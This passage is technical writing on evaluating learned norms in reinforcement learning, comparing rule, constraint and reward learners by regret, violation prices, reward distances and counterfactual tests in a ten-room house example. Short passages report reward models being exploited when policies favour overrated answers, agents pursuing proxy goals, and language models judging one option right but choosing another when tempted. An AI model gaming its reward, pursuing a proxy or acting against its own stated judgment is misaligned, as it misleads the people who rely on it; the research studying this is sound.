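where V_E gives the value of starting in each state and following the expert's policy, and V_L does the same for the learned policy. Both use the true reward. The norm ‖·‖ₚ combines the gaps across states. With p = 1 it adds up their absolute sizes, and with p = ∞ it takes the largest.

They prefer this to counting the states in which the two policies agree, because one wrong action at a crucial moment can ruin a task. Counting has the same weakness in the ten-room house, where the rule learner and the reward learner each take the correct route on two of the four trips, but their mistakes have very different consequences. Inverse learning error can also be zero for two different policies if both are optimal, which is reasonable because no value is lost by following one instead of the other.

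In an ordinary MDP, no learner can achieve a higher value than an optimal expert, so the gap between their values never changes sign. With norms, a learner can earn more than a compliant expert by breaking them. If value means payoff alone, the absolute gap counts the constraint learner's extra unit on trip 2 as an error of 1, the same as if it had earned a unit too little. Regret keeps the sign, so the extra unit gives a regret of −1, which is a better score than the compliant expert's 0.

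### Why the objective needs a violation price

Suppose the tester compares each learner's mean payoff with 9.25, the most that a compliant agent can earn on the four trips.

| | Mean payoff | Regret, payoff only | Violations per trip | Regret, price of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 6.5 | 2.75 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Constraint learner | 9.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Reward learner | 10 | −0.75 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
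| Everything forbidden | 4 | 5.25 | 0 | 5.25 |

The payoff-only column ranks the reward learner first, with the lowest regret, because it breaks the norm most often. Replacing negative values with zero wouldn't help, since the reward learner would then tie with an agent that followed the true norm perfectly. Negative values can also cancel out losses. An agent that gains 2 by entering an occupied bedroom on one trip and loses 2 through a needless detour on another has a regret of zero.

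To fix this, the true objective has to include a violation price, the number of reward units that one violation costs:

J(π) = E[payoff] − price × E[number of violations]

With a penalty of 5, the constraint learner's mean value is 9.5 − 5 × 0.25 = 8.25, and its regret is 1.00. The constraint learner now ranks first and the reward learner second. The best policy under this J still follows the norm, because entering room 1 gains only 2 units of payoff and entering room 2 gains only 1. The tester chooses the penalty, and a different choice can change the ranking.

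### Regret for a learner that is never too permissive

Lindner and colleagues define regret without a violation price. If F is the set of policies that satisfy the true constraints, S is the set that the learner accepts, and G(π) is a policy's expected reward, then

regret = max over F of G(π) − max over S of G(π).

This works for their method because S always lies inside F, so the best policy in S can't beat the best in F and regret is never negative. In the earlier lift example, the norm limits lift A to half of all trips, and the method accepts anything from 20% to 45%. If a new task gives a reward of 1 for each trip in lift A and 0 for each trip in lift B, the best compliant robot averages 0.50 per trip and the learner averages 0.45, so regret is 0.05. If the task rewards trips in lift B instead, the best compliant robot averages 1 and the learner averages 0.80, so regret is 0.20.

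The same formula gives a misleading result for a learner that forbids too little. The constraint learner accepts policies outside F, including one that enters room 2, and scores −0.25. A tester who uses this paper's formula therefore needs to check that every learned set in the comparison lies inside the true set, or else add a penalty for policies outside it.

### When regret falls to zero

The expected regret of Lindner and colleagues' method falls to zero as demonstrations accumulate, under the conditions given earlier (optimal demonstrators, linear rewards and test tasks from the same distribution).

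The proof uses the fact that the set of compliant policies has flat sides and a finite number of corners, and that for any given reward, some corner is optimal. If a demonstrator has already shown the best corner for the test task, the learner's set contains it and regret is zero; otherwise, there may be some regret. Because the demonstration and test rewards have the same distribution, the corners that are often optimal soon appear in the demonstrations, and any still missing are seldom optimal in the tests.

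For a chance of regret of at most δ with N corners, the theorem asks for

k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N)

demonstrations. With 10 corners and δ = 0.1, that is 459. If all 10 corners were equally likely, 22 would be enough, so the guarantee is cautious. A second theorem covers demonstrators who choose better policies exponentially more often but still make mistakes. Regret again goes to zero, but the bound is far too loose to guide data collection. With four features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a rationality parameter of 1, it asks for about 10¹⁸ demonstrations.

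The guarantee provides little assurance on unfamiliar tasks, because a new task may depend on a corner that none of the demonstrators' goals ever led them to. More demonstrations from the same people won't reveal that corner.

### Experiments in gridworlds and traffic

Lindner and colleagues ran gridworld experiments on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 "limited" cells. Four constraints restricted how often the agent could visit the limited cells. The researchers placed the cells at random and repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds and 26 numbers of demonstrations. They tested the learned norms on the original kind of task, on tasks with new goals, and in a grid where the agent's moves no longer failed at random.

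They compared their method with three reward-learning baselines, all of which add a learned penalty to the reward of the new task:

- Average IRL infers a separate reward function for each demonstrator and uses the average as the penalty.
- Shared Reward IRL splits each demonstrator's reward into a personal part and a penalty that everyone shares.
- Known Reward IRL receives the demonstrators' true rewards and infers only the shared penalty.

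A fourth baseline stores the demonstrators' own policies and picks the one that earns most on the new task.

The researchers scaled returns so that the best compliant policy earns 1. A return above 1 therefore implies a violation and corresponds to negative regret. They plotted violations separately, so a high return could not hide them. Their method never produced an unsafe policy, and its return approached 1 as demonstrations accumulated. The paper's main results section describes all the reward-learning baselines as unsafe, but an appendix reports that Average IRL and Shared Reward IRL became safe with more demonstrations in the original task, although they earned less than the best compliant policy. The stored policies did as well as the main method until the grid's dynamics changed, when they became unsafe.

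Known Reward IRL was given more information than the main method and still broke the constraints. This fits the earlier result that penalties cannot always reproduce a norm that limits averages. All the constraints in these grids limited averages, so the experiment gives little evidence about how the baselines would handle a strict ban such as "do not enter occupied bedrooms".

In the driving simulator, a car had to cross a four-way intersection. It could exceed the speed limit in at most 20% of steps, be too close to another car in 20%, leave the road in 10% and collide in 5%. Besides changing the car's goal from turning to going straight, the researchers tested a change from defensive to aggressive surrounding drivers. With about 200 demonstrations, their method earned high returns and stayed safe. The reward-learning baseline earned decent returns and usually avoided crashes, since crashing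 also reduced its reward, but it ignored speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with the reward. It broke the constraints much more often when the car's goal changed, probably because the learned penalty was no longer the right size.

The driving results come from only five random seeds. The constraint learner also used only the four features that the true constraints use, so it did not have to work out which features matter.

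### Distances between reward functions

Regret requires the tester to plan with every learned norm, which can take a lot of computation. When the learners output reward functions, the tester can avoid this planning by using EPIC, a distance between two reward functions introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020). EPIC first removes any potential shaping, a change to a reward function that leaves the best behaviour the same. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two functions over a sample of steps, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Two functions that differ only in shaping and positive scale have a distance of 0.

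Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that also account for the environment's transition probabilities. They measured regret as a fraction of the range between the best and worst policies' values, and proved that a small STARC distance guarantees low worst-case regret and a large one guarantees high worst-case regret. EPIC provides neither guarantee for regret measured this way. In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random worlds, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance.

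Both distances need two reward functions, so they can't score a formula or a forbidden set unless the tester invents a penalty. They can also mislead a tester who compares only the penalties. In the ten-room house, the reward learner's ten subtractions have a correlation of 0.87 with a table that gives the three occupied bedrooms equal penalties. Using only EPIC's correlation step, the distance is 0.25. Multiplying every subtraction by 3 leaves the distance unchanged, but it keeps the learner out of rooms 1 and 2 and reduces its regret from 1.75 to 0. Comparing complete reward functions, payoffs included, avoids this problem because the distance then depends on the relative size of payoffs and penalties.

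### Accurate rewards that lead to high regret

A learned reward can be almost perfectly accurate on the test data and still lead to very bad behaviour. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent has to go around a wall in a maze to reach a goal. A reward function called Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On steps recorded from an expert, who never goes near that spot, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was only about 0.00005.

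However, policies trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward, so their regret was about 25. The distance rose to about 0.40 when the researchers measured it on a mixture of expert and random behaviour, so broader test data exposed the error. The researchers designed Mirage to defeat distance measures, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

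The same problem affects reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training from human feedback. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it arises because the reward model is fitted to answers from the original language model, but training then changes which answers the language model gives. Periodically refitting the reward model, with more weight on answers that have become more likely, improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

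*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies a common training method that multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential function of its learned reward. Suppose the original model gives an answer once in 1,000 times, and the reward model overrates it by 10 units. If the other answers are equally good and the exponential has a scale of 1, that answer's probability rises from 0.1% to about 96%. A test on answers sampled from the original model would include the overrated answer only about once in 1,000 cases. The paper therefore gives more weight to prediction errors on answers that the trained policy favours, and derives its regret guarantees from that weighted error.

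### Which tasks to test, and how to combine them

Regret depends on the test tasks as well as the learned norm. Trip 5 is a possible addition to these tasks. On it, the learner can go through room 3 for a payoff of 10, go through room 6 for 9, or take the usual detour for 4. At a price of 5, the regret on each trip is as follows.

| | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 | Trip 4 | Mean, trips 1–4 | Trip 5 | Mean, trips 1–5 |
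|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2.75 | 4 | 3.00 |
| Constraint learner | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 4 | 1.60 |
| Reward learner | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.40 |

Only the reward learner avoids room 3, and this one extra trip is enough to rank it first. As with violation rates, the tester should choose the tasks in advance and include tempting ones.

Tasks with large payoffs can also dominate an average. Skalse and colleagues' fraction, which divides the loss by the range between the best and worst policies, helps with this. On the original four trips, the best policy has a mean of 9.25 and the worst, taking every detour, has a mean of 4, so the range is 5.25. The constraint learner loses 19% of that range, the reward learner 33% and the rule learner 52%.

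An average can hide a rare but serious failure. If trip 5 made up one trip in 1,000, the constraint learner's loss of 4 there would add only about 0.004 to its mean regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training to maximise average value, if it stops slightly short of the optimum, can produce an agent that pursues a proxy that usually matches the intended goal. This can happen because tasks where the proxy and the goal differ may be too rare to affect the average much. Under the paper's assumptions, training that minimises the largest expected regret rules this out.

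The largest regret alone leaves out smaller losses on other tasks. On the original four trips, the constraint learner and the reward learner both have a largest regret of 4, but the reward learner also loses 3 on trip 1. It is therefore useful to report both the mean and the largest regret, along with the task on which the largest occurs.

### Planner errors and ties

In a small house, a tester can find π* by listing every route. In larger worlds, the tester has to train a policy on the true objective, and training may not find the best one. The measured regret can then be negative, even when no norm is involved. In a second maze with the wall in a different place, Gleave and colleagues' policies trained on the true reward averaged −6.59, while those trained on a reward learned from preferences averaged −5.04. The apparent regret is −1.55, but no policy can beat the best one under the true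 reward, so the policies trained on the true reward must have been suboptimal.

The choice of policy for step 3 also matters. Two of the methods in that study train a policy alongside the reward. In the original maze, these policies had true returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about the same as policies trained on the true reward. When the researchers trained new policies on the finished reward functions, the returns fell to −27.3 and −30.7. Scoring only the original policies would therefore show almost no regret, even though new policies trained on the learned rewards have a regret of more than 20. This is another reason to train new policies for every learner with the same planner.

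Running the same planner with the true norm, the control used for violation rates, also works for regret. If the best possible value is 9.25 and the planner reaches only 8.75 with the true norm, 0.50 of a learner's regret would have occurred anyway. Similarly, some of the value in Lindner and colleagues' driving tests was lost because the optimiser failed to find an acceptable policy.

When policies tie for best under the learned norm, regret depends on which one the planner chooses. If the reward learner subtracted exactly 2 for room 1, rooms 1 and 7 would both score 8 on trip 1 under the learned reward. Regret on that trip would be 0 if the planner chose room 7, but 3 if it chose room 1. If the learned reward were zero everywhere, regret could be anything from zero to the maximum. The tester should report both the lowest and highest regret among the tied policies. If the learner's owner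 can't control how the planner breaks ties, the highest is the safer figure to use.

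## Absolute prohibitions and graded penalties

On the original four trips, the reward learner has the lowest regret when the penalty for a violation is 1, the constraint learner when it is 5, and the rule learner when it is 20. Before choosing a penalty, the tester has to decide what "forbidden" means in the true norm, and whether a violation can have a finite penalty at all.

### Four meanings of "forbidden"

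| Reading | When the robot may enter an occupied bedroom | Learners that assume it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Never, whatever it would gain | Rule learners; constraint learners with a hard limit |
| Emergency | Only if every permitted option is worse by more than a set amount | None of the three by default |
| Priced | Whenever it gains more than the violation price | Reward learners |
| Budgeted | As long as entries stay within an average limit, such as one in ten trips | Constraint learners with a soft limit |

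The emergency and priced readings often lead to the same choice. Suppose room 4 is locked on trip 2, so the robot can either earn 10 by going through room 2 or earn 4 by taking the detour. If the set amount and the price are both 5, the robot goes through room 2 under both readings. The priced reading still counts a loss of 5, while the emergency reading counts none because the entry was allowed.

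When room 4 is open, entering room 2 gains only 1 and is a mistake on both readings. On the priced reading, the robot can make up for the net loss of 4 by earning more on other trips, but on the emergency reading it can't.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik) draws on the philosophical distinction between right and wrong, which do not come in degrees, and good and bad, which do. This distinction explains part of the disagreement between learners, because a forbidden set sorts actions into right and wrong, while a penalty table grades them as better or worse.

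Papers use "soft constraint" with two different meanings. In Liu and colleagues' survey, a soft constraint limits an average. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for a constraint with a penalty for each violation, where the agent tries to keep the total penalty low. Testers should check which meaning each paper uses before comparing their results.

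Demonstrations can't prove that a norm is absolute, because a high enough penalty explains compliant behaviour as well as a ban does. But if demonstrations show careful people entering room 1 when the gain is 30, perhaps because of a fire, then the norm against entering isn't absolute and its penalty is at most 30.

### Violations first, or violations at a price

A lexicographic score ranks learners by violation rate and uses payoff only to break ties. This suits an absolute norm, because no payoff can make up for a violation.

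In the ten-room house, the rule learner comes first under this score, followed by the constraint learner and the reward learner. The rule learner would still come first if it earned almost nothing. A ban on every room, which earns 4 and causes no violations, would come second, ahead of the constraint and reward learners, which both break the norm.

When the score includes a graded penalty for violations, which learner scores best depends on the size of the penalty. The table gives the regret at five penalty sizes and, for comparison, includes a planner that follows the true norm.

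| Violation price | Rule learner | Constraint learner | Reward learner | Planner with the true norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 12 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5.25 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.75 | 4.75 | 9.25 | 0 |

The reward learner has the least regret below a price of 2, the constraint learner between 2 and 12, and the rule learner above 12. The tester can calculate these crossing points directly, because two learners tie when

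price = difference in mean payoff / difference in violations per trip.

For the rule learner and the constraint learner, this is (9.5 − 6.5) / (0.25 − 0) = 12.

With a penalty of 1, the planner that follows the true norm has a regret of 0.25, while the reward learner has none, even though it enters two occupied bedrooms. Going through room 1 on trip 1 gains 2, which is more than the penalty, so the best policy breaks the norm. A tester who regards the norm as a prohibition should therefore leave out penalties below 2, the largest gain from breaking it on these trips.

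A high enough scoring penalty for violations gives the same ranking as the lexicographic score, but how high depends on the learners. The rule learner ranks first once the penalty exceeds 12, but the ban on every room doesn't overtake the constraint learner until the penalty exceeds 22. As with penalties that replace a ban, no single scoring penalty is high enough for every violation rate.

An infinite penalty is a poor substitute for a lexicographic score. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a doctor choosing between three medicines. One has a 20% chance of killing the patient, another 1%, and the last a tiny fraction of 1%. If death counts as an infinite loss, the expected loss is infinite for all three medicines, so they rank equally. A lexicographic ranking compares the chances of death first and selects the safest medicine. In the ten-room house, an infinite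 penalty would likewise give the constraint learner and the reward learner the same score, although one breaks the norm twice as often as the other.

The tester should report regret over the whole range of penalties and mark the part that the residents consider reasonable. Crossing points, the penalties at which two learners tie, are unreliable when the learners' violation rates are close. If one learner's payoff is higher by 3 and its violation rate is higher by 1 percentage point, the two tie at a penalty of 300. If the true difference in rates is half a point, they tie at 600. The tester should give a range for each crossing point and say whether the penalty applies to each entry, each minute in the room or each run.

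### Absolute norms under risk

So far, each route either went through an occupied bedroom or didn't. Absolute norms are harder to apply when nobody knows whether an action will break them. Smith and Jackson (2006) raised this problem for moral theories in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes their example, in which a skier is endangering several people's lives. Someone could save them by killing the skier, but doesn't know whether the skier is endangering them on purpose.

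Huemer considers three ways to extend an absolute norm to such cases. One is to forbid an act only when it is certain to violate the norm. But almost nothing is certain, so the norm would almost never apply. A robot that was 99.9% sure someone was in a bedroom would be allowed to enter if the gain were large enough.

The opposite approach is to forbid any action that has any chance of causing a violation, which would rule out almost every action. As Huemer points out, anything a person does might break a promise they have forgotten. Similarly, a robot with imperfect sensors would not be allowed to enter any room.

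The compromise is to forbid actions whose chance of a violation is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and the robot has two errands, each through a different bedroom with a 4% chance of being occupied. The norm permits each errand, whether or not the robot does the other. But if the chances are independent, doing both gives a 1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8% chance of at least one violation, so the norm forbids the pair.

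Obligations have the reverse problem. If the robot must check on any resident who has more than a 5% chance of having fallen, and two residents each have a 4% chance, it doesn't have to make either visit. But if the two visits count as one round, the chance that at least one resident has fallen is above 5%, so the robot must make the round. Huemer's example is a donor choosing between poverty relief and two struggling artists. Neither artist alone is likely enough to produce a masterpiece to deserve the money, but the chance that at least one of them will is high enough.

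### Replies to the problem

One reply is to apply the threshold to whole sequences of actions, so that the first errand uses up most of the allowed risk. Huemer tests this on criminal courts that convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold. Over millions of trials, these courts would still almost certainly convict someone innocent, so an absolute norm against punishing the innocent would rule out the whole system. If each person counts only their own actions, a juror who took a small risk in one trial would need stronger evidence in the next. Similarly, a robot that had used up its allowed risk could never run another risky errand.

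Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the threshold in *Deontology, Individualism, And Uncertainty* by basing the norm on what each person is entitled to object to. In the errands example, each resident faces only a 4% risk, so the robot may run both errands. This defense works well when the risks fall on different people.

Huemer objects that limiting the risk to each person can lead to terrible choices. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier has two ways to end a war and save many lives. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, or destroy a city chosen at random from ten, each with a million civilians. The limit forbids the shooting but not the bombing, because each civilian has only a 10% chance of being in the chosen city. A tester who uses a per-person limit should also report the expected total number of violations.

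Another reply is that absolute norms cover only intentional harm, and people usually know what they intend. Huemer answers that this removes only some of the uncertainty, because someone who deliberately harms a suspect may not know whether the suspect is innocent.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that the difficulty affects every absolute norm that judges an action without comparing it with the alternatives. No such norm can at once give a verdict on every action, permit some risks, forbid some uncertain violations, and give the same verdict on the same risks whether they are described separately or together. He argues that other kinds of absolute norm can meet all these conditions, including one that forbids any action that is more wrongful than it has to be, given the alternatives.

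A lexicographic ranking is comparative in this way because it selects the option with the lowest chance of a violation. But Martin Smith points out that even a tiny chance of a violation can then override everything else. Suppose a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. If lives come first, the driver must stay at home, however many headaches the painkillers would cure.

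Smith considers letting people ignore risks below a threshold, such as 1 in 5 million. But whether a risk falls below the threshold can depend on how they describe the outcomes. If someone hands over a random pill from a pile of 10 million, 10 of which are poisoned, the chance that it is poisoned is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. If handing over each poisoned pill instead counts as a separate outcome, each outcome has a chance of 1 in 10 million, and the person can ignore all of them.

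Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal, meaning that they would need an explanation, rather than outcomes that are merely improbable. A fatal accident on a short drive in a sound car would need an explanation, such as a sudden brake failure, so we can ignore that risk. But we can't ignore the risk of picking a poisoned pill at random, even if the pile contains only one, because picking it would need no explanation. Dividing an outcome into smaller ones doesn't make any of them more abnormal.

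This is hard to use in a simulated test, because a designer who programs a robot to slip on 1% of steps has made slipping a normal event. The tester would have to judge which random events count as abnormal.

Huemer's preferred solution is to give every norm a finite weight. If a certain violation has weight W, a violation with probability p has weight p × W. With a violation penalty of 20, each of the two errands has an expected penalty of 0.8 and the pair has 1.6, so if each is worth doing, both are. Splitting an outcome into parts also leaves the total unchanged. W can be so large that only an extreme gain outweighs it, but the norm is then no longer absolute. Huemer accepts this, and doubts that any evidence favors absolutism over this more moderate view.

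The budgeted reading avoids the conflict between the two errands if the limit applies to the average risk per trip, because two trips with a 4% risk each still average 4%. However, the robot could then take no risk on nine trips and a 50% risk on the tenth, and still average 5%.

### When no learner can avoid every violation

In Glazier and colleagues' simulated grids, each action has a 10% chance of failing, and the agent then takes a random action. An agent passing next to a forbidden square can land on it by accident, so even the best planner may not reach zero violations.

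Suppose every route to the kitchen passes an occupied bedroom, and the robot has a 1% chance of accidentally entering it. A tester who insists on zero violations would have to reject every robot that goes to the kitchen and accept one that never moves. As with planner errors, the tester can subtract the unavoidable violation rate, which is the lowest rate any policy can achieve while completing the task.

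The lexicographic score still gives too much weight to small differences in the chance of a violation. It ranks a route that has a 0.9% chance of a violation and earns 4 above one that has a 1% chance and earns 9.

Treating similar violation rates as ties can make the ranking circular. Suppose the tester ignores differences of less than half a percentage point, and learners A, B and C have violation rates of 0%, 0.4% and 0.8% and payoffs of 6, 7 and 8. B beats A on payoff and C beats B on payoff, but A beats C on violations, so no learner ranks first. The tester can avoid this by comparing every learner with one fixed limit, such as half a percentage point above the lowest achievable rate, and ranking those within it by payoff.

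A robot can also have a clean record by luck. If it takes a 10% risk of a violation on every trip, it has a 35% chance of making ten trips without one. In a simulator, the tester can estimate the risk the robot took by repeating each route many times.

### Learning penalties from demonstrations

Glazier and colleagues' method learns graded penalties from behaviour. It is given the ordinary reward and searches for the penalties that, when subtracted from it, make the demonstrations most likely. Because the ordinary reward is fixed, the penalties are in the same units as that reward.

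In the 9-by-9 grids, a straight move lowers the reward by 4, reaching the goal raises it by 10, and each violation lowers it by 50. An agent would therefore take up to 12 extra straight moves to avoid a violation that is otherwise certain, so on a grid this small the penalty works almost like a ban.

To compare their method with Scobee and Sastry's, which outputs bans, Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty into a probability that the action is forbidden:

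probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ) / σ))

σ measures how widely the rewards vary in the grid. With a cut-off of 0.6, which counts penalties above about 1.4σ as bans, their method produced fewer false positives than Scobee and Sastry's with few demonstrations, and about as many with more. However, an action with no penalty gets a probability of 27%, so testers should treat these numbers as scores, not calibrated probabilities.

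In random grids with action failures, the method found most of the constraints and rarely added false ones. But violating any true constraint carried the same penalty of 50, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can distinguish serious violations from minor ones.

Glazier and colleagues also wanted agents to make trade-offs the way people do. They combined a policy that ignores the constraints with one that takes the learned penalties into account. One version averages the two policies' probabilities for each action. Another uses a psychological model in which attention switches at random between the goal and the constraints while preferences build up.

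The psychological model can reproduce the compromise effect, people's tendency to choose a middle option. Suppose the goal-seeking policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constrained policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The psychological model can make the middle action more likely than either of the others. A weighted average of the two policies cannot, because it always gives the middle action 1/3 and at least one of the others 1/3 or more.

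Across 100 random grids, the agents that used the psychological model took shorter paths and broke fewer constraints than those that used averages. But a planner generated all the demonstrations, so the results are evidence that the agents perform well, but not that they make trade-offs as people do. Glazier and colleagues left experiments with people for later work.

### Preference margins as evidence of severity

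*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) separates whether something is forbidden from how bad it is. For each feature, such as being in a red zone, its program learns a yes-or-no variable and a weight. The penalty is the weight if the variable is "yes" and zero otherwise.

The program learns from groups of runs that an expert has ranked, for example as good, bad and very bad. A standard model of such rankings gives the probability that the expert prefers run A to run B as

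P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)),

where r is a run's average reward, here with the scale set to 1. The ranking shows which run is better but not by how much. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore subtract a margin m from r_A. If r_A is 3 and r_B is 1, the probability is 88% without a margin but only 50% with a margin of 2. To get back to 88%, the program has to learn rewards that differ by 4.

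In one test, an agent moved towards a goal past an orange zone with a penalty of 10 and a red zone with a penalty of 100. Without margins, the program identified the two zones as the only constraints. A version without the yes-or-no variables also gave weight to harmless features. The expert then added that the gap between bad and very bad runs was about four times the gap between good and bad ones. With margins chosen to match this ratio, the program learned much more accurate penalties.

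The improvement in severity came from what the expert said about the gaps, and the ratio in this test matched the true rewards. People may find such ratios hard to judge, so a tester should also try the method with inaccurate ratios.

Papadimitriou and Brown also compared their program with Inverse Constraint Learning, a soft-constraint method that Gaurav and colleagues published in 2022. One simulated robot received a penalty for going beyond position 8, and another for going beyond position 10. The mean squared errors in the learned positions were 0.07 and 0.20 for Papadimitriou and Brown's program, and about 70 and 103 for Inverse Constraint Learning. Inverse Constraint Learning was therefore off by about 8 and 10 units, which fits the observation that it tended to place the limit near the robots' starting point.

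The comparison favours the newer program, because that program received 100 good and 100 bad runs, labelled as such. Gaurav and colleagues' method received 200 runs presented as good, some of which broke the constraint. The test also measured only where the limit was, not how severe the penalty was.

### Scoring severity separately

A tester should score detection (whether the learner found the forbidden actions) separately from severity (whether it gave them the right weight). The severity score should include only the forbidden actions the learner detected, because a missed norm would otherwise count against the learner twice. A ban has no severity, so this score is undefined for the rule learner and the constraint learner.

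Suppose the true penalty is 5 for every occupied bedroom. The reward learner's detection is perfect if any penalty counts, but its penalties are 1.5, 0.5 and 2. They average 1.33, about a quarter of the true penalty, and the largest is four times the smallest although all three should be equal.

The learner commits both of its violations on the four trips because its average penalty is too low, and scaling up all its penalties enough would prevent both. The uneven weights would still matter on other trips. If the tester multiplied the penalties by 3.75 to raise their average to 5, the penalty for room 2 would be only 1.9, so the learner would enter that room if doing so gained 3.

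If the demonstrators never broke the norm, their recordings set only a lower limit on the penalty, so the tester should be more lenient about learned penalties that are too high than about those that are too low.

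## Counterfactual queries and changed environments

The rule learner breaks no norm on the four trips, although its rule is about door colour and the true norm is about occupied bedrooms. The rule and the norm agree on rooms 1 and 2, so the wrong rule still keeps the robot out of both. Good conduct in familiar situations is therefore weak evidence that a program has learned the norm. Counterfactual queries provide better evidence. They are questions about what a learned norm permits or leads to in a situation the tester has deliberately changed.

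Trip 5, the extra trip from the regret scores, is such a query. Its permitted room, worth 9, is now room 9 instead of room 6. This makes no difference, because both rooms are unoccupied and neither has a red door. As before, only the reward learner avoids room 3, which is worth 10.

| | Violations, trips 1–4 | Violations, trips 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 0 | 1 |
| Constraint learner | 1 | 2 |
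| Reward learner | 2 | 2 |

The rule learner's clean record depended on which trips the tester chose. This failure shows that the rule about red doors is not the true norm. It doesn't mean that the learner used its evidence badly, because the demonstrations could not have revealed the ban on room 3.

Moving a resident is a harder test. Suppose the resident of room 1 moves to room 6, so the true norm now forbids rooms 2, 3 and 6. The learned norms stay the same, because they refer to door colours or room numbers. The rule learner's F1 falls from 0.57 to 0.29 and the constraint learner's from 0.50 to 0. If any penalty counts as a ban, the reward learner's F1 falls from 1.00 to 0.67, because its list of penalised room numbers was correct only before the move.

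### Changes that separate rival explanations

On trip 1, people go through room 7 for a payoff of 8 instead of room 1 for 10. They might be obeying a norm about occupied bedrooms or one about red doors. They might also dislike room 1 enough that they would give up 3 units of payoff to avoid it, or use room 7 out of habit. The table shows the route each explanation predicts after a single change.

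| Change to trip 1 | Norm about occupied bedrooms | Norm about red doors | Dislike of room 1, worth 3 | Habit of using room 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | room 7 | room 7 | room 7 | room 7 |
| Close room 7 | detour | detour | room 1 | no prediction |
| Raise room 1's payoff to 20 | room 7 | room 7 | room 1 | room 7 |
| Move the resident out of room 1 | room 1 | room 7 | room 7 | room 7 |
| Paint room 1's door white | room 7 | room 1 | room 7 | room 7 |

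No single change separates all four explanations, but together they do.

Changing the goal can help distinguish between explanations that forbid different regions. Liu and colleagues illustrate three forbidden regions that each explain the same recorded path. If the tester moves the goal so that the shortest path crosses only one of these regions, a learner that forbids that region will go around it, while learners that forbid either of the other two will take the shortest path.

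Giving the agent a different body tests whether the learner has confused the norm with one robot's way of moving. If every recorded robot had wheels, a learner might conclude that wheels must not touch a bedroom floor, rather than that robots must stay out of bedrooms, and a robot with legs would then walk in.

The tester can add an irrelevant habit to the demonstrations instead of changing the test. For example, every demonstrator could pause in the hall even though skipping the pause carries no penalty. The tester then checks whether the learner treats the pause as compulsory.

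### A ban and a small penalty in a new environment

In the shortcut example from Liu and colleagues' survey, experts take a path worth 9 instead of one worth 10. Either a ban on a state or a penalty above 1 would explain this choice. Liu and colleagues then change the payoffs to tell the two explanations apart.

Write the penalty as 1 + η, where η is a positive number. In the new environment, the shorter path still earns 10, but the other path earns only 9 − 2η. An agent that follows the ban takes the path worth 9 − 2η. For an agent with the penalty, the shorter path is worth

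10 − (1 + η) = 9 − η,

which is more than 9 − 2η, so the agent goes through the state. If η is 0.5, the comparison is 8.5 against 8.

Any finite penalty can fail in this way, but that doesn't make the ban correct. If the experts only disliked the state, and it lowered their reward by 1.5, the agent with the penalty does what they would have done, while the agent with the ban takes a path they value 0.5 less.

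A tester can find the size of a learned penalty by varying the gain from entering the forbidden state until the agent changes its route. If the penalty is between 0 and 16, ten queries that each halve the range narrow it to an interval about 0.02 wide. In the ten-room house, the reward learner would change its route at gains of 1.5 for room 1, 0.5 for room 2 and 2 for room 3. A learner that still refuses to enter at a gain of 16 may have learned either a ban or a larger penalty.

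### Asking for a verdict and observing a choice

In a verdict query, the evaluator asks whether an action would be allowed. In a choice query, the evaluator puts the learner in the situation and records what it does. The table gives the results of both for the three occupied bedrooms, where any penalty counts as a verdict of "forbidden".

| | Room 1 (trip 1) | Room 2 (trip 2) | Room 3 (trip 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
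| Rule learner | forbidden, avoids it | forbidden, avoids it | allowed, enters |
| Constraint learner | forbidden, avoids it | allowed, enters | allowed, enters |
| Reward learner | forbidden, enters | forbidden, enters | forbidden, avoids it |

The reward learner gives three correct verdicts but makes two wrong choices. Conversely, the constraint learner's verdict on room 3 is wrong, but it would still correctly choose room 8 if trip 4 offered a route through room 3 for a payoff of 1.

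Language models can judge that one option is right and then choose another. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests this with 248 short scenarios that tempt someone to do wrong. In one call, the model picks the option the person should choose. In a separate call, it plays that person and chooses from the same options. Each scenario also has a matching version without the temptation.

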